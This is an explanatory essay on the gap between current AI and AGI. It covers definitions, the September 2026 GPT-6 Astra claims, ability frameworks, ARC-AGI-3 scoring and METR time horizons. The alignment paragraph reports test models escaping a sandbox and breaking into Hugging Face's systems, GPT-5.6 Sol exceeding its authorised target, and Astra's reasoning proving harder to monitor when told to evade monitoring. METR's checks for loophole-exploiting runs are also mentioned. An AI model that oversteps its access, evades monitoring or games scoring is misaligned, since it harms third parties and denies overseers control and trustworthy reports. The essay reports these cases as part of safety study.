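# How far current AI is from human-level general intelligence, and whether to act before it arrives

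## What artificial general intelligence means and why the distance to it is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across essentially all mental tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does only one thing well. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and several of its rivals have made AGI their stated goal. As of late 2026, the best AI systems can write software, prove new theorems and operate ordinary computer programs, and some prominent people believe AGI arrived that September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Other researchers disagree, partly about what the systems can do and partly about what AGI means.

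The size of the gap between current AI and AGI depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and distinguishes this human-level AI from "economy-level" AI. The strictest definitions cover any mental task a person can do. ARC Prize, the testing foundation behind *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, comes close to that by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

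For more than a decade, the best known result on how close together prime numbers keep occurring was that infinitely many pairs lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model then helped to lower it to 186. How much closer to AGI this ability puts the model depends heavily on which definition of AGI is used.

- By OpenAI's charter, slightly nearer at most. Few people earn a living by proving theorems, so the result counts mainly as a sign of skills that might carry over to other jobs.
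- By the standard of the well-educated adult, no nearer at all. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities at up to 10 points each, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, already had all 10 for mathematics. Its total was 57 out of 100, with nothing for storing new long-term memories, and no theorem could raise that.
- By the strictest standard, nearer by one item on a very long list. Research mathematics belongs on the list, since some people can do it, but a single ordinary task beyond the system's reach would still keep it short of AGI.

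Forecasts also vary with the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, it was 2116. Both dates now look outdated, but the 69-year gap between them comes from the difference in the question, not from disagreement about the technology. Definitions do not explain all the variation, though. The study also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

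Researchers and writers also disagree about which people AI should be compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and treats beating the sample's median as a much weaker result than reaching its 99th percentile. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, objects to random samples in *Do we already have AGI?* because employers hire people who specialise in a job, and he uses skilled humans as the standard instead. A system can meet one of these standards years before it meets the next.

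### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud was the first to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. He suggested it to Ben Goertzel as the title of a book, which appeared in 2007. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, tell this history and quote the book. It describes AGI, without mentioning people, as systems with some self-understanding that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new kinds.

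The omission was deliberate. Goertzel belonged to a small group of researchers who kept talking about thinking machines when most of the field considered the subject disreputable, and they fully expected machines to surpass people. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told the science journalist George Musser. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were general but not very good.

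Superintelligence is a level of ability beyond AGI, at which AI far exceeds the best human experts at nearly everything. Todd reports a more exact definition from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which requires the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional at virtually all mental tasks. Musser found that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence or consciousness. People who use the word that way will naturally think AGI is a long way off.

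### How current systems work

A current AI model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the network predicts each next word in enormous amounts of text, and a computer adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the right word more likely. Predicting well takes more than grammar, since continuing a physics problem requires some physics. For this reason, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that this narrow task produces general ability. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and further adjustments to the weights make successful attempts more frequent. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors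 for Astra and gave other AI models a significant role in supervising the training. The weights normally stay fixed after training.

A model becomes an agent when software, which engineers call the harness, runs it in a loop. The model receives a goal and a view of the situation, such as a computer screen, and chooses an action, such as a click or a command. The harness carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task is done. The model's weights do not change as it works, so it usually keeps track of what it has learned by writing notes and rereading them later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that this simple trick had gone "unreasonably far". One dispute about AGI is whether such note-taking amounts to learning. Burnell and colleagues recommend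 testing the model and its tools together, but they concede that the same model then counts as more intelligent when it has a better harness.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. A very able system can still be badly aligned. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model stays within its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, went beyond the target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on one known failure, but OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where it was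 told to evade monitoring, which makes good behaviour harder to verify.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with people. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation first tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. Astra's score depended on its harness, the software around the model. It scored 62.7% with a plain harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. With the second harness and at its highest effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.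 ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should manage the games with the plain harness. It also points out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman said of AGI, "I think we're there", but he was speaking for himself and left readers to decide whether the model qualified for them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He was vaguer in a Stratechery interview before the announcement, where he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that most people's threshold would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one.

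Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes the whole post, which also mentions the 100,000 Nvidia processors behind Astra and 400,000 more to come. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang had said much the same in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him a quite different test, whether an AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Nvidia's own earlier definition was passing professional exams with top marks. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* reports that on an earnings call he called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". With so many different standards, it is hard to say what would have shown his claim to be wrong.

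The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, made the same complaint about both men. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, that no generally accepted test for AGI exists, and that nobody has evaluated Astra on several abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. That is a prediction, but under the strict definition a few such things would be enough to show that Astra is not AGI. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney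 argued that no definition is stable enough for anyone to judge the claim, which would also mean that sceptics cannot establish that Astra falls short.

There is a respectable case that AGI has already arrived. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it had come with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, which made them general. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the advisory firm Forrester accuses the critics of shifting the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. Joscha Bach and Goertzel, two of the older AGI researchers whom Musser interviewed, were not persuaded. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less reading and computing power to reach the same level. Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself.

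Much of the dispute is about whether a system with broad abilities counts as AGI if it also has a serious weakness. Some months before Astra, Todd described AI as superhuman at some tasks and worse than almost all humans at others, and concluded that it was not yet AGI on any of the prominent definitions. Astra has since overcome some of the weaknesses he listed, such as web navigation. On the definition that covers essentially all mental tasks, the claim that AGI has arrived is unproven because nobody has tested the full range.

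### The argument for preparing early

People who disagree about the word still have to decide how much to do before AI reaches the human level, however they define it. The case for acting early runs in four steps:

1. A gap remains between current systems and AGI.
2. It may close before safeguards, laws and technical methods are ready.
3. People could not correct some failures of sufficiently powerful AI afterwards.
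4. So people must do some of the work in advance.

Brockman and Huang would deny that a gap remains. If they are right, the preparations are late, but that is little reason to drop them. A more serious objection is that AGI may be the wrong thing to watch, because dangerous abilities can arrive before it. Todd thinks AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and OpenAI classed Astra's hacking abilities as "critical" while people were still arguing over AGI.

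The claim about timing depends on when AGI will arrive and how long preparation will take, and both are uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI companies, put AGI one to four years away, while the survey medians are decades away. Someone who trusts the later dates, or who thinks governments and engineers can move quickly once they see the need, can reasonably prefer to wait.

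The most contested step is irreversible failure, the claim that some attempts will be critical tries, where a failure leaves nobody able to try again. Opponents answer that engineers have always learned from accidents. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI studied the failure, built a test from it and trained a model that passed. But people were still able to respond to that breach, and the dispute is about failures that would rule out another attempt.

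Even someone who accepts all this must decide which work to do early. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that it would need new alignment techniques as its models became more powerful, and tests to show when the current ones were failing. This can be a reason to start now or a reason to doubt that work on today's models will be of much use later. Sarma and colleagues borrow their answer from defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack they think unlikely if it would be grave enough, without first agreeing on the odds. They think help for displaced workers can respond to effects as they appear in the labour market, but plans for AGI arriving in the near term should be made beforehand, with explicit triggers for revising them.

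## How current systems compare with human mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human mental abilities, which draws on more than a century of testing and which almost all the major one-to-one intelligence tests now follow. The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who remember word lists well usually remember stories well too, both tests probably draw on one underlying ability. Psychologists applied this method to many collections of tests and arrived at a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities, such as searching a complicated picture quickly, at the bottom.

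In the AI version, the scores for the ten domains add up to a percentage, and 100% means AGI. Each domain is worth 10 points, split among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation (discovering an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone). Hendrycks and colleagues leave the choice of tests to a grader, who reads the description of each ability, uses the best tests available at the time and decides how many points the system has earned. Because there is no fixed exam, companies cannot train their models on it, but two graders can arrive at different totals.

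| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
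| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what one has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 lost 43 points, including 10 for long-term memory storage and 16 for sight and sound, counting the part of working memory that deals with images and sounds. It lost another 7 for speed, mostly because it was slow with anything other than text and numbers, and 4 for hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

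These scores date from October 2025. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no comparable figure for GPT-6 Astra. Some rows must be out of date, because GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation and Astra has since done very well at games whose rules are not explained.

### Whether an average can measure generality

An AI can score 90% and still be unable to learn a job. An AI bookkeeper with full marks in nine domains and zero for long-term memory storage would score 9 × 10 + 0 = 90%. Suppose that on Monday the manager explains that one client's invoices count from the date of delivery, that another client always pays late and that the firm's tax adviser wants the figures in a particular layout. The bookkeeper applies all this perfectly until the session ends. On Tuesday it still knows accounting but remembers nothing about the firm,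 so the manager has to explain everything again. After a year it is no more useful than it was on its first morning, while a mediocre trainee would be running the accounts by then.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point with the example of a system that scores 90% but has "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the score in each domain along with the total. An AI with 9 points in every domain would also score 90%, but unlike the system with amnesia, it could learn the job.

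Averages work better for people because human abilities are correlated. Someone who does well on half of an intelligence test will probably do well on the other half, and factor analysis used such correlations to identify the broad abilities. A machine that learned from text may not show the same pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues cite some evidence that AI systems do, from research in which many of their abilities rose together with the computing power used in pre-training. But GPT-5, which scored 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage, has a profile that no healthy adult has.

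Using the lowest domain score instead of the average would fit the strict meaning of "general", because a single missing ability would be enough to fail. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, which would hide the large improvement between them. The average is a reasonable measure of progress, but a poor test of whether AGI has arrived. A high threshold partly fixes this. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses a score above 95%, which a system cannot reach without more than half the points for memory storage. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition.

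### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind do not give a total score. Their framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues has no separate domains for attention and metacognition. It does have one for speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

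In their method, evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers have never seen. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of adults. Then they calculate the percentage of adults the system beats on each faculty, which produces a profile of ten percentiles.

By this method, a system that scores below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. Most people would fail this standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰, or 1,024) would be above the median on all of them. Because they are related, the true share is larger, but it must still be well below half. The profile also still relies on averaging, because each faculty's score combines many tasks. A system could therefore do well on "learning" overall while failing at the kind that takes months.

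The framework is still a plan, and its published profiles describe invented systems. Burnell and colleagues also found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They built the framework on Levels of AGI, a scheme Google DeepMind presented in 2023 that rates a system separately on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. The newer framework defines more fully what counts as a wide range.

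### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 covers far fewer abilities than either framework, but most of the leading models of 2026 have a score on it. In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, such as a picture of a door or green for "go". Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, and nothing happens between turns. Nobody explains the rules, so the first level is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games. The foundation keeps 110 of them private, using 55 to test the leading companies' models and 55 for a competition.

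The score depends on how many actions the player needs, because the designers regard intelligence as learning efficiently. For each level they divide the human baseline by the AI's number of actions and square the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% on the level. An AI that needs 100 would score 1%, but in practice the foundation stops the AI at five times the baseline, where the score is 4%. An AI that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, capped so that one lucky shortcut cannot make up for failures elsewhere. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

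Squaring makes middling scores look worse than they are. An AI that finished every level of every game but took twice as many actions as people would score only 25%. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would score well below 100%. To include a game, the foundation required that at least two of the ten people who tried it finish every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

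Scores rose very fast. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to February 2026, still listed interactive learning as an unsolved problem. When the full benchmark came out in March, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Squaring does not explain so low a score, since an AI that matched people only on the first level of a five-level game would get almost 7%. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100% on 17 November.

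Astra with its better harness needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI learned to solve the games. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do or better. But AI is still much more expensive than people. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the human testers earned about $13 per game before bonuses.

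### Why one model gets two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scores 70.3% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies on equal terms. Other models show the same gap.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
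| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The difference comes mostly from memory. OpenAI investigated in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see a list of recent moves and its own short notes, but not the plans that led to them, so it had to work the game out again on every turn. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier part of a long session and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

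The effect was larger still with Astra. It scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

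ARC Prize had good reasons to be wary of harnesses. Before the launch, it paid researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the others. With such a harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The human ingenuity that went into the software did not carry over to new games. When OpenAI published its results, ARC Prize replied that it left out companies' own settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder.

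But a setting that preserves a model's reasoning is very different from a strategy guide, because it contains no hints about the games. OpenAI also uses it in its ordinary products, and no human tester had to forget their reasoning after every move. The adapter score seems the better measure of what today's AI can learn to do. The standard score is better for comparing models, and it also shows how well a model can decide for itself what to write down.

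### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize does not count a full score as proof of AGI, and it builds a harder test whenever AI catches up with the last one. In its 2026 competition, teams wrote programs that had to run offline. Faisal reports that the best one, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra played different games, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. Still, if a program built for a contest can score that high, a high score does not require general intelligence.

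Companies can also train their models for this kind of game without seeing the hidden ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that, on earlier ARC puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct numbers for the colours without being told the code, presumably because it had seen so many similar puzzles in training. The Decoder describes a test of Opus 5 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though the test cannot show what Anthropic trained on.

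The AGI Society assessed Astra against the many tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since 1950. It found that Astra did well in some areas, scoring 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. For other tests, it had no results for Astra itself. On Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The tests also include the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and ten tasks proposed by Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who said that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality.

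The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. In the week of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof is excellent evidence of what AI can do, but it is weaker evidence of Astra's abilities because a stronger internal model found it and Astra only put it into formal language and checked it.

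### Long-term memory and continual learning

When someone learns a colleague's name, the memory lasts because their brain has changed. An AI model's weights do not change during use, so new information exists only in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. That information is lost when the session ends or the window fills up, unless something outside the model has saved it. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, such as the name of a person it met yesterday or a format agreed earlier in the week. Models also lack continual learning, the ability to improve through experience, for the same reason. Engineers cannot simply keep training a model while it is in use, because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier.

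There are several ways around the problem:

- **Longer context windows.** An engineer can put a whole set of documents in front of the model. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, strains the model's attention and breaks down on work that needs weeks of accumulated experience.
- **Notes and summaries.** In the games, Astra's notes record rules and positions in a compact shorthand of its own, something like algebra.
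- **Searchable records.** The harness stores everything and the model looks up what it needs. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the competition's prize for papers with a system that lets a model search its complete game history by writing code.
- **Small updates to the weights.** Engineers can attach a small set of extra weights and keep adjusting those while the main network stays fixed. Of the four, this is the closest to learning in the human sense.

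Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for the first of these and for the use of search to make up for poor recall, because in both cases a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system can do, not how it does it. By their standard, a bookkeeper that reliably consulted a good notebook would get credit for remembering. Much of the disagreement about memory results from this difference in approach.

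The 2026 results support the use of notes, since keeping reasoning and summaries was enough to turn poor players into nearly perfect ones. But the designers meant each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, and the rules never change. A job involves months of small corrections, many of which nobody thinks to write down, and we cannot tell from the games whether notes are enough for that.

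Khoja and Hiscott sort the missing abilities by the size of the advance each needs. They expect most to need only ordinary research and engineering. They think continual learning needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. They don't think it needs anything as fundamental as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They also call continual learning the most uncertain item on the list. Their estimate, from October 2025, is an informed guess by people with a stake in the framework.

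### Seeing and understanding the physical world

Early models with vision could name the objects in a picture but not count or mentally rotate them, a little like a person who sees the picture for a fraction of a second. Khoja and Hiscott report quick progress since then. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a system can keep track of where things are, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, still below the average person.

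Some of the models' difficulty with visual puzzles comes from perception rather than reasoning. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual pattern-completion test of intelligence, the best models scored between 15 and 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures. With the descriptions, they beat most people. Models also receive each ARC-AGI-3 grid as text, so Astra's success there shows that it can work out unfamiliar rules but is almost no evidence of how well it interprets images.

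Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to solve most of this. They are less convincing on world modelling, the intuitive grasp of how physical things behave. On IntPhys 2, in which a system judges whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance, so there is no trend of improvement to extrapolate. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that world modelling may need more fundamental advances.

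AI systems have made some progress in 2026. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and the AGI Society lists a score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. But both tasks involve screens, which have tidy shapes and readable text, so a system could do very well at them and still fail to anticipate physical events, such as a glass falling.

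### Gary Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, who signed the ten-domain definition, thinks this way of building AI is flawed and rejects the belief that larger language models will close the gap. At the Royal Society in October 2025, according to R&D World's summary, he called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and said people overrate them because they readily see a mind behind fluent text. He argued that the rule that more data and computing power produce better models is only a trend, like the steady shrinking of computer chips, and was already fading. He described GPT-5 as "just okay" after years of promises. He also said that models fail when a task differs from their training, a weakness of neural networks he first wrote about in 1998, and that they make absurd mistakes, such as drawing five hands when someone asks for three.

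Marcus would rather build either systems made of different parts, as he believes the mind is, or specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. He doubts that AGI is the right goal for now. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who had argued that raw computing power always wins in the end, has since praised Marcus's criticism of language models.

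Marcus was half right about scaling. The ARC Prize Foundation agrees that enlarging pre-training alone did not produce flexible reasoning, and in March 2026 models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on its first set of puzzles, from 2019. But companies then added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to 100% in eight months. It would have been badly wrong to conclude from GPT-5 that progress was about to stall.

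Marcus's case for hybrid systems has some support. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a program without any neural network that searches for simple rules and solved 13% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, it scored 31.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, though, so a hand-built hybrid is not necessary. But when Astra can run code, it makes something like a hybrid of itself. In one ARC-AGI-3 maze it wrote separate programs for finding a path, fighting guards and predicting patrols. Marcus could fairly say that these symbolic programs do part of the problem-solving, and his opponents could answer that a language model wrote them.

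The absurd mistakes are harder to assess, because the examples come from older models and don't show how often such mistakes happen. Newer models are still uneven. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many kinds of everyday use, and he still prefers another model for most of his work.

That leaves his oldest claim, that these systems fail outside their training. The best evidence against it so far is that Astra solved nearly all of the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, which are deliberately unlike the public ones. The best evidence for it is the Witness result, but that concerns Opus 5, which scored less than half as much as Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. A fairer test would need a kind of problem that no company has had time to train for. ARC Prize plans to release such a test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with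 tasks that require new ideas and not just working out someone else's rules.

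## How much human work current systems can do

People who do well on tests of reasoning and memory can still be bad at a job, and so can AI. A more direct way to measure the gap is to give AI systems work that people do for a living and see how much of it they finish. The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The longest horizon METR has reported rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. Many people misread that number, and it is much higher than anything AI manages on ordinary office work.

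### How METR measures the time horizon

A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. "Length" means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
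2. It pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR's reviewers then look for runs in which the agent exploited a loophole in the scoring.
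4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It can be written as

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log₂(H ÷ t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, H is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. At 80% the left-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39 ÷ β halvings below the 50% horizon. A flat curve puts the two horizons far apart.

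A model's time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability can be very far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's late-2025 horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 11. Claude Mythos Preview's horizons in early 2026 were about 16 hours and 4 hours. If the new tasks behave like the old ones, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon between two and a half and seven hours.

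Gary Marcus thinks even an 80% success threshold is too lenient. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), he wrote that a graph requiring only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which shows how little a long 50% horizon implies about reliability. The figure is extrapolated rather than measured, and METR declines to publish 99% horizons because they would need many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to small changes in method.

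### What a 27-hour horizon means

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take people. It is often mistaken for how long the AI can work by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task rather than a thousand-hour one, because a thousand people could split the work. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

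A 50% horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon is a little over two hours, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

METR times professionals who have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might need 20 minutes.

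*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the 27-hour figure from METR's update of 20 November, which added harder tasks with checkable answers. The older tasks had become too easy to tell the best models apart, and METR warned from May that any measurement above 16 hours on them was unreliable. The paper also reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

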